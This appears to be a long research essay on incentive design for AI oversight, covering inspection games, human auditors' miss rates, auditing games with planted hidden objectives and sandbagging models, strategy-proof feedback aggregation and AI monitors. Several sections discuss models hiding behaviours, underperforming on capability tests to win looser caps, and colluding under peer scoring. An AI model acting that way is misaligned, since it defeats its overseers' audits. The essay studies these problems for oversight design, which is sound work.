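A judge can also be right for a bad reason. She might reject a false medical claim because its defender sounded arrogant, or because she objected to a step that was correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that most oversight studies record whether the judge accepts or rejects an answer but seldom test whether she found the real error. They collected solutions to problems in medicine, science, programming and other fields, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. One set contains arguments that are right that a program is faulty but wrong about where the fault is. A judge who can't tell these from sound criticism may do well until debaters learn to make up faults.

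Even asking judges to point to the error wouldn't show whether they understood the rules of the debate. Liu and colleagues at least checked comprehension of the task before the main debate. A stricter test would use debates in which the rules and the judge's opinion lead to different verdicts. For example, the instructions might say that a debater caught lying about a quotation loses, and the debater with the right answer is caught doing this. A judge who understood the rules should vote against that debater, but a study that scored only accuracy would count the vote as a mistake.

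## Auditing games and the human inspector

An inspector has to decide for herself where to look, whereas a debate judge chooses between arguments that other players bring her. The party under inspection may want the inspector to look in the wrong place. Economists study this problem with a model called the inspection game, which they apply to tax audits, arms control and pollution.

### Why neither side can settle on one move

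A factory can save money by dumping its waste in a river. If it dumps, it gains 1 if no inspector visits that day and loses 4 if one does. A visit stops any dumping in time. The inspector loses 1 for each visit and 10 if nobody stops the dumping. Each cell lists the inspector's payoff first.

| | Factory complies | Factory dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Visit** | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| **Stay at home** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

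If the factory were certain to comply, the inspector would stay at home. But if she were certain to stay at home, the factory would dump, and then she would want to visit. When both move at once, neither has a dominant strategy, and in the only equilibrium both randomise.

If the inspector visits with probability *p*, dumping earns the factory on average

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−4) = 1 − 5*p*.

Complying earns the factory nothing, so it is indifferent between complying and dumping when *p* = 0.2. More generally, if a violator gains *g* when unchecked and loses *c* when caught, the inspected party is indifferent at an inspection rate of *g*/(*g* + *c*). The factory's dumping rate follows from the inspector's payoffs in the same way. She always loses 1 by visiting, and her expected loss from staying at home is 10 times the probability of dumping, so she is indifferent when the factory dumps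 one day in ten.

The inspector could hardly find the 20% inspection rate by studying her own payoffs, because it depends only on the factory's. Rauhut and Junker (2009) point out an odd consequence in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. If the factory's loss from being caught rises from 4 to 9, a rational inspector cuts her visits to 10%, and the factory dumps as often as before.

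The inspector's problem changes if she is an employee who bears the effort of a visit but not the harm from dumping. Her payoff is then 0 if she stays at home and −1 if she visits, so staying at home is obviously dominant. A developer who pays auditors a flat fee and never checks their work has given them a similarly easy game, in which their best strategy is to skip the work the developer wants done.

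### Publishing a rate

The inspector does much better if she can announce an inspection rate and stick to it. At an announced rate of 21%, dumping loses the factory 0.05 on average, so it complies. Her average cost is then 0.21 a day, compared with 1 when both sides move at once. She no longer has to guess what the factory will do, as long as she knows roughly what it stands to gain and lose.

But the inspector now expects to find nothing, so every visit looks like a waste of money. A regulator might therefore announce a high inspection rate and secretly make fewer visits. *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory* (Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx, 2015) reports an experiment that included this temptation. Preliminary checks of overall pollution helped less than expected when the regulator could break its word. Random inspection also depends on commitment in theory. *Costly State Verification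 with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a principal who can order costly inspections of an agent. She inspects some types of agent at random if she can commit fully, but her preferred equilibrium contains no random inspection when her commitment is limited.

One solution is to let a device decide. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who commits to a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify. The paper also shows that when the number of inspections is fixed and the inspected party can count them, it can safely cheat once they run out. If the same factory faces one visit in ten days, the paper's formula gives a probability of 1/14 for a visit on each of the first nine days and 5/14 for the last. The factory complies until the visit and then dumps, with a 9/14 (64%) chance of having at least one day left to do so. If the inspector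 instead decided independently each day, with a probability of just over 20%, the factory could not use past visits to predict future ones, but she would need about two visits on average, and sometimes more.

### How people inspect

Rauhut and Junker tested the theory with 196 people in Leipzig. Over 30 rounds, some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, inspectors would check 83% of the time with the small fine and 20% with the large one, and the theft rate would be 50% with either. Inspectors responded less to the fine than predicted, checking too rarely when it was small and too often when it was large. The larger fine reduced theft, although the theory predicted no effect.

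That helps inspectors deter people, but it may not help against an AI system trained over many rounds against the same inspectors, because such a system could come closer to the best reply than the Leipzig thieves did.

Practice seems to help inspectors find the right rate. In Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues' *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2016), 17 pairs played as employer and employee for at least 70 rounds. The equilibrium rate was 75% for both inspecting and shirking. Employers inspected 70% of the time overall and about 75% in the last third of the experiment. Employees shirked only 46% of the time. When employers could also reward employees without inspecting them, shirking fell to 15% and inspections to 32%. But these employers could tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, which an overseer of an AI system often can't do.

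An average rate doesn't show whether the inspections were unpredictable. An employer who repeatedly inspected for three days and rested on the fourth would inspect at exactly the right rate, 75%, but any employee could learn when to shirk. Neither experiment's averages can rule out such a pattern.

People also tend to check some claims more than others. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) ran a card game with 192 people. A sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and claimed a value for each. The receiver turned over one card and then accepted or rejected the hand. She wanted to accept only hands worth at least 11, while the sender always wanted her to accept. When the sender claimed a good hand and the two claims differed, receivers checked the higher one 65% of the time. But senders with a high card and a bad hand usually told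 the truth about the high card and exaggerated the other. Receivers made the right decision 78% of the time when they chose which card to check and 77% of the time when the sender chose, so having the choice barely improved their decisions.

### When flaws are rare

Real inspectors often miss a violation even when they look in the right place, especially if violations are rare. The discussion so far has assumed that they always see it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

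Experienced inspectors miss rare targets too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets, and studies have found miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. This is partly because, when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one and quicker to decide that there is none. Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that they also look at fewer objects in each image.

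An inspector who misses some dumping has to visit more often to deter it. If she recognises only a share *d* of the dumping that takes place during her visits, the factory is indifferent when she visits with probability 0.2/*d*. With a 30% miss rate, she has to visit on 29% of days instead of 20%. If she misses more than 80%, the factory gains by dumping even if she visits every day. Successful deterrence may also make her worse at noticing dumping, because she would rarely see it.

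Remedies have been disappointing. Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known cancers did not catch more cancers than having each image screened twice.

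These are quick visual searches, so the same percentages may not apply to reading code or an AI agent's activity log, where an auditor may spend several minutes on each item. The situation is similar, though, in that almost everything she reads will be harmless. UK AISI wants researchers to measure the effect in trials with human auditors, and to find out how much AI tools help them and what risks the tools add. It suggests realistic tasks, such as finding real security flaws in unfamiliar code.

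### Losing the skill to supervise

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this now applies to people supervising AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer."

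Mitchell and colleagues describe two ways human oversight can weaken. The quicker is approval fatigue, in which an agent asks for permission so often that the user stops reading what she approves. The slower is loss of skill, in which someone who no longer writes code or weighs evidence herself gradually becomes worse at judging how a machine does it. They cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

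Mitchell and colleagues argue a position, and much of their evidence concerns general use of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it doesn't establish how fast an auditor's skill declines. The argument also applies differently to non-experts. They have little skill to lose, but they risk never acquiring any, because reviewing finished work teaches them less than doing it.

### Audits of language models with planted flaws

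Since 2025, researchers have tested auditors on language models in which another team deliberately planted flaws. The auditors aren't told what the flaw is, but the organisers know and can score the result. These games resemble a search more than the factory example, because a model with a planted flaw doesn't decide each day whether to misbehave and a published inspection rate won't deter it.

In the first well-known auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how developers score AI systems. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing about the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

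A later game went much worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to say which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one model correctly. It had flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still below the average of two and a half it would get by tossing a coin for each model.

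One team and five models are too few to estimate how often auditors fail. The game was also deliberately hard, because the first team could give honest models odd habits that looked suspicious. Still, these auditors had prepared their techniques in advance and spent an average of 48 hours on each model, which a lay auditor would not be able to do.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained them not to admit to it. Some flattered users, others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because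 a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe.

With ordinary chat alone, the AI auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models, the auditor averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

Better evidence often failed to help. In some cases the auditor ignored a useful tool, and in others a noisy tool distracted it from behaviour it would have found by chatting with the model. Sometimes the auditor misread evidence that described the behaviour directly. When one model became increasingly excitable over a conversation, the auditor received summaries saying so but concluded that the model was flattering the user. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that an auditor can easily check a suspicion against evidence but has difficulty thinking of the right one.

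None of these three studies used lay auditors, so they can't show how well a non-expert would do. If Sheshadri and colleagues are right about which part of auditing is hard, a non-expert should do better when checking a specific suspicion than when investigating a whole system.

### Letting a device choose what to inspect

A designer could have software select what to inspect and a person answer one narrow question about it. The newest debate protocols similarly select a random sub-claim for the human to judge.

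The model that flattered Anthropic researchers makes a good example. Each of its reviews might look reasonable alone, and the AI auditor rarely discovered the favouritism through ordinary chat. An audit could instead work like this:

1. The designer lists 50 employers that a user might mention.
2. Software draws a piece of work and two employers at random, then asks the model to review the work once for a user from each.
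3. A person reads the two reviews, with the employers' names removed, and says which is more critical.
4. Software counts how often each employer's users got the kinder review.

Each employer appears in 4% of the pairs, so 2,500 comparisons would include about 100 involving Anthropic. If the model treated everyone alike, the person would judge the review for Anthropic's user to be kinder in about 50 of those. If the model always favoured Anthropic's users and the person judged only 70% of the pairs correctly, that number would be about 70. An impartial model would produce a result that high less than once in 10,000 times, so the person's random mistakes do little harm to the test.

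The person doesn't need to set an inspection rate, decide where to look or wonder what the model is hiding. She also doesn't have to watch for something rare, because one of the two reviews is nearly always more critical than the other. This might avoid the problem baggage screeners have, but it would need testing.

Random selection has drawbacks. A designer who already suspected favouritism towards Anthropic could test for it with 100 comparisons instead of 2,500. In Burdea and colleagues' card game, a receiver could check a card at random and accept if the sender claimed a good hand and that card matched the claim. She would then be right at least 73% of the time, however cleverly the sender lied. The best rule she could commit to, which uses the sender's claims, would make her right 81% of the time. The real receivers were right 78% of the time, but their senders didn't always lie well.

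Sampling is also a poor defence against a single disastrous act. If dumping gained the factory 100 instead of 1 and still cost it only 4 when caught, the inspector would have to visit on more than 96% of days to deter it. She should check every action of that kind.

### Recognising a flaw and reporting it

The audit of the reviews works only because somebody thought to vary the user's employer. If the model's favouritism depended on something missing from the list of things to vary, the person could answer every question correctly and the audit would still miss it, so experts may have to write the list.

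A narrow question can still be difficult. Most people can tell which of two reviews is harsher, but someone who can't read code can only guess at an equally narrow question, such as whether a line of code sends data outside the company. Choosing which lines she inspects at random doesn't help her understand them.

Finally, the auditor has to report what she sees. The receivers in Burdea and colleagues' study rejected 95% of the hands in which they caught a false claim, but rejecting a hand took one click and they earned money for doing it correctly. An auditor who reports a flaw may have to write a justification, delay her colleagues' work and take the blame if she is wrong, while if she says nothing, probably nobody will know she saw it.

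Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose a device sends the inspector to the factory on 25% of days, which should be more than enough to deter dumping. If she recognises 90% of the dumping that happens on those days and reports 80% of what she recognises, the factory's chance of punishment is

0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 18%,

and dumping pays again. A designer can measure how often she recognises and reports flaws by planting some, and can pay her for finding them. For a real flaw that nobody else has noticed, the designer has only her report to go on.

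## Reporting rewards and beliefs truthfully

An auditor usually has to report only whether she found a flaw. In other protocols, people rate how good an outcome is or estimate how likely a claim is to be true, and these numbers are easier to skew than a yes-or-no answer. Someone may skew a rating to pull an AI system towards what she wants, or skew a probability because the payment rule makes an honest estimate look risky.

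### Averages and medians

Suppose three people rate from 0 to 10 how cautious a medical chatbot should be, and their ideal points are 2, 5 and 9. If they report honestly and the developer takes the average, the target is 5.33. The third person can raise it to 5.67 by saying 10. The first can lower it by saying 0, and if both exaggerate, the average is 5, close to the honest result. Averaging mainly hurts people who stay honest while others exaggerate. If the first person says 0 and the third still says 9, the target falls to 4.67.

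Using the median, or middle report, removes this temptation. The last reporter gets a target of 5 whether she reports 9 or 10. She can change the median only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from her ideal. The middle reporter already has her ideal. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for all three, provided that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each prefers outcomes closer to her ideal. This condition fails for someone who wants either a very cautious chatbot or a very frank one and dislikes everything in between.

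If the three report at the same time, honesty is not obviously dominant. The reporter who wants 9 could get 0 by saying 9, if both others say 0, and could get 9 by saying 3, if both others say 9. To see that honesty is best, she has to hold the other reports fixed and compare case by case. She might still manage this by comparing neighbouring numbers, as in Zhang's alternative test. Moving from 7 to 8 changes the median only when one rival is at 7 or below and the other is at 8 or above, and the change brings the median one point closer to 9.

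### Voting rules that are obvious

Sophie Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2017 that no order of questions makes honesty obviously the best strategy when the median answer is chosen, or even in a majority vote between two options. Suppose three reporters vote between a reward of 4 and a reward of 6, and the first to answer wants 6. If she says 6, the other two may both choose 4. If she says 4, they may both choose 6. The best result of lying is therefore better for her than the worst result of honesty, and the same problem arises whoever goes first.

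A unanimity rule gives reporters no reason to lie. Suppose the reward stays at 4 unless all three reporters agree to 6. A reporter who prefers 6 loses nothing by agreeing, since refusing guarantees 4, and one who prefers 4 can secure it by refusing.

When the outcome can be any point on a scale, Bade and Gonczarowski found that, among rules that choose a point whenever everyone agrees it is ideal, only "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism" have an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) version. In these, one person chooses freely within a middle range, and others can stop her from going further out. If the person who wants 9 has this role and the free range runs from 3 to 7, she can ask to go above 7, but the other two will refuse and the result will be 7, whereas the median would have been 5.

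In 2020, Pablo Arribillaga, Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme worked out exactly which generalised medians have an OSP version. This family of rules for choosing a point on a scale contains every strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences that leaves all outcomes possible. Some of the rules add fixed votes to the real ones. With three reporters and two fixed votes at 5, for example, the target rises above 5 only if all three want it higher, and then only to the lowest of their ideal points. A developer can run this rule by asking each person in turn whether to go up one step, which makes answering honestly obviously dominant. But if two people want 9 and one wants 5, the target stays at 5, whereas the plain median would be 9. Obviousness again requires a large compromise, and for ratings I expect most designers to prefer the plain median with a good explanation.

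### Raters who want to steer a model

Raters who train language models mostly compare pairs of answers and never state a number. They can exaggerate all the same. Developers usually infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If a rater values two answers at *r*<sub>0</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub>, the model assumes that she picks the first with probability

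exp(*r*<sub>0</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>0</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>1</sub>)).

A difference of 1 means she picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 5 means 99%. Someone who slightly prefers answers with jokes can appear to prefer them strongly by choosing them every time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse raters who misreport their preferences to influence the finished model. They show that two recent methods for combining feedback from people who disagree are not strategy-proof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting. With one of these methods, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, this rater disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that doesn't matter to her or anyone else.

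They also prove that with *k* raters and no restriction on their preferences, any strategy-proof method can be limited in the worst case to 1/*k* of the best achievable average welfare, however much data the developer collects. The proof treats training as an election, in which a strategy-proof rule must either let one rater dictate the outcome or choose between two fixed options. That rater may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two fixed options may be worthless to everyone.

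As a remedy, they propose a cautious version of the median. The developer estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and trains the model to do well even if the estimates are somewhat off. This requires the strong assumption that the model can vary every feature independently of the rest. If the estimates were perfect, the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature.

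A rule that responds to how strongly raters feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier joke example, suppose two raters value jokes at +1 each and a third at −10. Honest reports add up to −8, so the model stops joking, which is best for the group as a whole. But either of the first two raters can bring the jokes back by claiming +10. If the model uses the median instead, no rater can gain by misreporting, but the median is +1, so the model jokes even though the third rater strongly dislikes it.

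With real data, the proposed method is only approximately strategy-proof. If each rater makes *n* comparisons and there are *d* features, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. With *k* raters, the loss in welfare has two parts, one proportional to √(*d*/*k*) and the other to *k*√(*d*/*n*). Adding raters shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. Doubling the number of raters without enlarging the second part requires four times as many comparisons from each. Both bounds also get worse if a rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly.

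Most hired annotators probably don't care enough about the finished model to manipulate it. The results matter more if developers invite political groups, companies or the public to shape a model, because some of them will have a stake in the outcome. Since the method reduces to majority votes, which have no OSP version, honest participants may not see that exaggerating gains them nothing.

### Paying for honest probabilities

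Judges and raters often say how sure they are as well as what they prefer. A judge who only names a winner can't shade her answer by degrees, but one who states a probability can. To reward honesty, a designer can use a quadratic score. If she gives a claim probability *q*, she earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² when it turns out true and 1 − *q*² when it turns out false. These are the scores for someone who believes that the probability is 0.7:

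| Report | Score if true | Score if false | Average, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Honesty gives the best average. In general, a person with belief *p* who reports *q* earns on average

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²,

so the last term is what a false report costs her. Honesty is not obviously dominant, since it may earn 0.51 while a report of 0.9 may earn 0.99. The incentive is also weak close to the truth. An error of 0.1 costs only 0.01.

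Scoring people's confidence in their own choice can distort the choice. Suppose a rater is asked to pick the best of four answers and then state the chance that her pick is right. She is 60% sure of one answer and certain that another is wrong. If she picks the first and reports 60%, she scores 0.76 on average. If she picks the answer she knows is wrong and reports a probability of zero, she scores 1 for certain. The designer can avoid this by scoring her probability for a statement fixed in advance.

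If the score is an amount of money, people who dislike risk will also shift their reports towards 0.5, where the payment is certain. The binarized scoring rule addresses this by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

### When explaining the incentives backfires

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule by telling students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a random draw had picked a red urn over a blue one, and then asking them for that number. Repeating it gave a student the best chance of winning $8, and the instructions in every version said that honest reporting would maximise the chance of winning. The versions differed in how much else students learned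 about the payment, and about 60 students took part in each.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| Only that honesty gives the best chance | 21.7% |
| Also a description of how the computer decides who wins | 24.5% |
| Also the exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% |
| All of this, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

Students who saw the exact chances made nearly twice as many false reports as those who received only the assurance. Their errors leaned towards 50%, unlike those of students without the figures. In a further version, students began with no figures but after each round saw the chance their reports had earned. Practice with feedback helped bidders in auctions, but it made these students report less truthfully. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

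The figures show why a report near the middle is tempting. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% can report 70% instead. If the urn is red, her chance of winning falls from 96% to 91%, but if it is blue, it rises from 36% to 51%. The gain is three times as large as the loss, and she has to weight each by its probability to see that reporting 70% lowers her overall chance of winning. The drop is only one percentage point, worth eight cents. Some students said they chose 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever color the urn was.

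That could be a mistake or a preference for safety. Danz and colleagues tried to separate the causes by comparing versions. They attribute about 38% of the false reports on chances other than 50% to the task itself, 25% to trouble combining the two chances, and 37% to something else about the incentives. They also had 162 people choose directly among the pairs of chances, without asking about beliefs. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance, and they again leaned towards the middle.

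Shading of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which students estimate their chance of coming first in a group of four. Without payment figures, women's estimates were 15 percentage points lower than those of men who had performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was four points and no longer significant. In an oversight protocol that gives confident judges more weight, the same shading would hide some of the difference in judges' confidence. At the average pull Danz and colleagues estimated, judges with true beliefs of 70% and 80% would report about 67% and 71%.

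A rater with a hard question can't just copy a number, and she may need an incentive to think. The experiment provides some evidence on this, because students also updated their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn. A third of those estimates were far from the correct value when students knew the exact chances, compared with about 25% to 28% in most other versions. The effect is smaller, but it still doesn't favour showing people the exact chances.

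Later studies have mostly reached the same conclusion. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review many such tests and conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared two paid methods with simply asking people and found that the paid methods took more mental effort. 190researchblog reports in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* that payment did not make reports more accurate on average, and that the binarized rule led to larger errors than simply asking, even among people who were good with numbers.

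The easiest response is to assure people that honesty is in their interest and give the details only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 students who received this assurance asked for them. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this approach, since incentives should work because people understand them. It also requires people to trust designers, whose assurances have sometimes been false. Li recalls that the American medical match once told applicants that honest ranking was in their interest when it wasn't, and that Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auction. Both seem to have been honest mistakes.

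### Bets and lotteries

Another way to learn a belief is to compare a bet with a lottery. The reporter states how likely she thinks a claim is, and a computer draws a number from 0 to 100. If the number is higher than her report, she gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of a prize. Otherwise she wins the prize if the claim is true. Suppose she believes the chance is 70% but reports 90%. If the computer draws 80, she keeps the bet, which by her own estimate has a 70% chance of winning, when a truthful report would have given her a ticket with an 80% chance. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives of a method of this kind also increased false reports, because people misunderstood the incentives.

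A protocol can also elicit the same belief one step at a time, using a clock that rises or falls through the percentages. *Obvious belief elicitation* (2019) proves that a rising clock, proposed by the economist Edi Karni, has no obviously dominant strategy, whereas a falling one always does. Suppose the clock falls from 100%, and the computer has secretly drawn a number. If the reporter stops the clock before it reaches that number, she gets the bet. Otherwise, she gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning. If she thinks the bet has a 70% chance of winning, she has no reason to stop at 80%, because waiting until 70% gives her either the same bet or a better ticket.

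On a rising clock, she gets the ticket if she stops the clock before it reaches the computer's number, and the bet if she doesn't. If she stops at 40%, she might get a ticket with a 100% chance of winning, while if she waits until 70%, she might get the bet. The best result of stopping too early is therefore better than the worst result of waiting.

Even a rising clock may help people report their beliefs accurately. In *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, Hao and Houser (2012) compared Karni's clock with asking participants to state their beliefs directly. The clock produced more accurate reports when enough of the participants were naive. If the rising clock lacks obvious dominance, that property can't explain the result. Going through the choices one step at a time seems to help in itself, as with the replays of sealed-bid auctions.

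### When nobody learns the answer

A score or a bet requires somebody to eventually find out whether the claim was true, but for many oversight questions nobody will. The designer could instead compare one rater's report with another's, which economists and computer scientists call peer prediction.

The crudest version pays two raters when they agree. Suppose 90% of an AI system's answers are good, and each rater independently recognises a good or bad answer 80% of the time. Because bad answers are rare, an answer that one rater thinks is bad has only a 31% chance of being bad, and there is only a 38% chance that the other rater also thinks it is bad. The first rater is more likely to be paid if she says "good", so she lies even if the other rater is honest.

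Peer prediction corrects for this by turning each report into a forecast of what the other rater will say. If she says "bad", the designer records a 38% chance that the other rater will say "bad", and if she says "good", the designer records a 22% chance of that. The designer then pays her using a quadratic score, based on the forecast and what the other rater says. As long as the other rater is honest, she gets the best average score by reporting honestly, because that produces the right forecast.

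The advantage is tiny, though. By the formula above, a false report lowers the expected score by (0.38 − 0.22)², or about 0.03 on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. The designer also has to know how common bad answers are and how reliable the raters are, or the forecasts will be wrong.

Honesty is also only one of several equilibria. If the other rater always says "good", a rater's best reply is to do the same, and both then score about 0.95, compared with an average of about 0.81 for honest raters. Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, with a score of 0.62. Reports in these two equilibria contain no information.

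In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had online participants play a peer-prediction game repeatedly, and the participants learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, even when honest reports paid more. When pay did not depend on peer prediction, most participants consistently told the truth. Strangers who rate different batches and never see their scores would find it harder to coordinate, but raters who get feedback and repeat the task might drift into uninformative reports without any agreement. A flat fee looks safer than peer prediction for people who otherwise have no reason to lie.

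### When the AI system reports

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) reverses the roles, so that people design the mechanism and the AI system reports its preferences, abilities and knowledge. The report may be a score on a safety evaluation, answers in an interview or the system's record during a trial period. People use the report to set the system's permissions or rewards, and then the system acts.

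Honest reporting is therefore not enough. A system might deliberately underperform during testing and use its full abilities after release, so the mechanism has to make reporting honestly and then obeying better for the system than any combination of lying and disobeying. Designers have one advantage because a system can only understate its abilities on a test, since it can't pass one that is beyond it.

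In the simplest example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the system can observe the number, but its objective is to overshoot it by a fixed bias. People can only cap the action. The best cap is 1 minus the bias, or the system's own upper limit if that is lower.

Suppose more capable systems are also more biased. A system that can take actions up to 0.8 has a bias of 0.22, and one that can reach 1 has a bias of 0.3. If people knew which system was which, they would cap the weaker one at 0.78 and the stronger one at 0.70. But if the caps depended on a test, the stronger system could get the higher cap by underperforming. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, to prevent this, caps must never fall as scores rise. When bias increases with capability, testing is therefore no better for people than giving every system the same cap. When bias decreases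 with capability, the ideal caps rise with the score anyway, and testing works as well as knowing the truth. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. This is sensible if capability brings danger, but it also rewards a system for hiding what it can do.

Peer scoring looks more promising among AI systems than among people. Rewards in training cost no money and have no natural ceiling, so a designer can multiply an advantage of 0.03 by a million. Bergemann and colleagues show that peer scores can support any behaviour the systems are capable of, provided that systems with different aims or abilities also hold different beliefs about one another. Their result guarantees only that honesty and obedience form an equilibrium. It doesn't show how to rule out other equilibria, including collusion. The designer also needs to know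 what each kind of system believes about the rest. Bergemann and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Qiu and colleagues that avoids this requirement by having another model supply the predictions. Training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive.

People may also delegate the job to a weaker AI monitor that can see the stronger system's bias but has its own bias. They must then decide how much power to give the monitor. The table shows the average squared error when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

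| What the monitor may do | Stronger system has no bias | Stronger system has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system or use a fixed action | 0 | 0.09 |
| Choose which actions to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the system's rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Simple approval is best if the chance of the larger bias is below about 9%, letting the monitor choose the permitted actions is best between about 9% and 12%, and letting the monitor set rewards is best above about 12%. Someone who can't estimate that chance to within a few percentage points can't tell which arrangement to choose.

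Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that avoids this choice and needs only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor reports the stronger system's bias, and the rewards cancel the reported bias. Each set of rewards also includes rewards for two extreme actions, which the stronger system takes only if the monitor misreported. The monitor dislikes those actions too, so it does best to tell the truth, and the stronger system then does exactly what people want.

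This works against a monitor that lies, but it makes honest mistakes more harmful. Suppose the monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05 and the upper extreme action is 1.8, the value Bergemann and colleagues use to illustrate the menu. The stronger system then takes the extreme action 5% of the time, and the average squared error is about 0.036. If a monitor with a bias of 0.1 set the rewards freely and made the same mistake, the error would be 0.0225. Before using such a menu, people would have to judge how accurately the monitor can measure the bias, as well as how much they trust it.

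## Making a protocol easier to play correctly

People often misreport in a strategy-proof mechanism even after they have learned exactly how it works, because they can know the rules without seeing why honesty is in their interest. A designer can try a different kind of explanation, or change the game itself by asking smaller questions, adding judges or letting the AI systems cooperate.

### Explaining why honesty pays

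Under deferred acceptance, the usual method for matching students to schools, honest ranking is a dominant strategy, but proving this takes real mathematics. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2026) describes the mechanism to one student at a time. First, the other students' rankings determine a menu of schools open to you. Then you get the school on that menu that you ranked highest. Your ranking can't change the menu, and an honest ranking gets you the school you like most on it.

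To find your menu, the organisers run a hypothetical match without you, in which the schools make the offers. The menu contains every school that ranks you above the student it ends up with. In the earlier example, Dina prefers school Y to X and X to Z. Suppose that without her, X would get Eli, Y would get Finn and Z would have a free place. Her menu is X and Z, because X ranks her above Eli and Z has room, while Y ranks her below Finn. She gets X if she ranks the schools honestly, but would get Z, which she likes less, if she put it first.

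The same outline works for other rules. Suppose three people rate how cautious a chatbot should be, and the developer takes the median. The other two ratings mark the ends of a range, and the target is the point in that range closest to your own rating. If the others say 2 and 5 and you want 9, you get 5, and exaggerating can't move the ends of the range.

Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no small change to the usual description of deferred acceptance can include a menu, because the description would have to keep track of far more than a single provisional match. Organisers who want to use a menu therefore have to explain a procedure that looks quite unlike the familiar one, and participants have to believe that the two give the same result.

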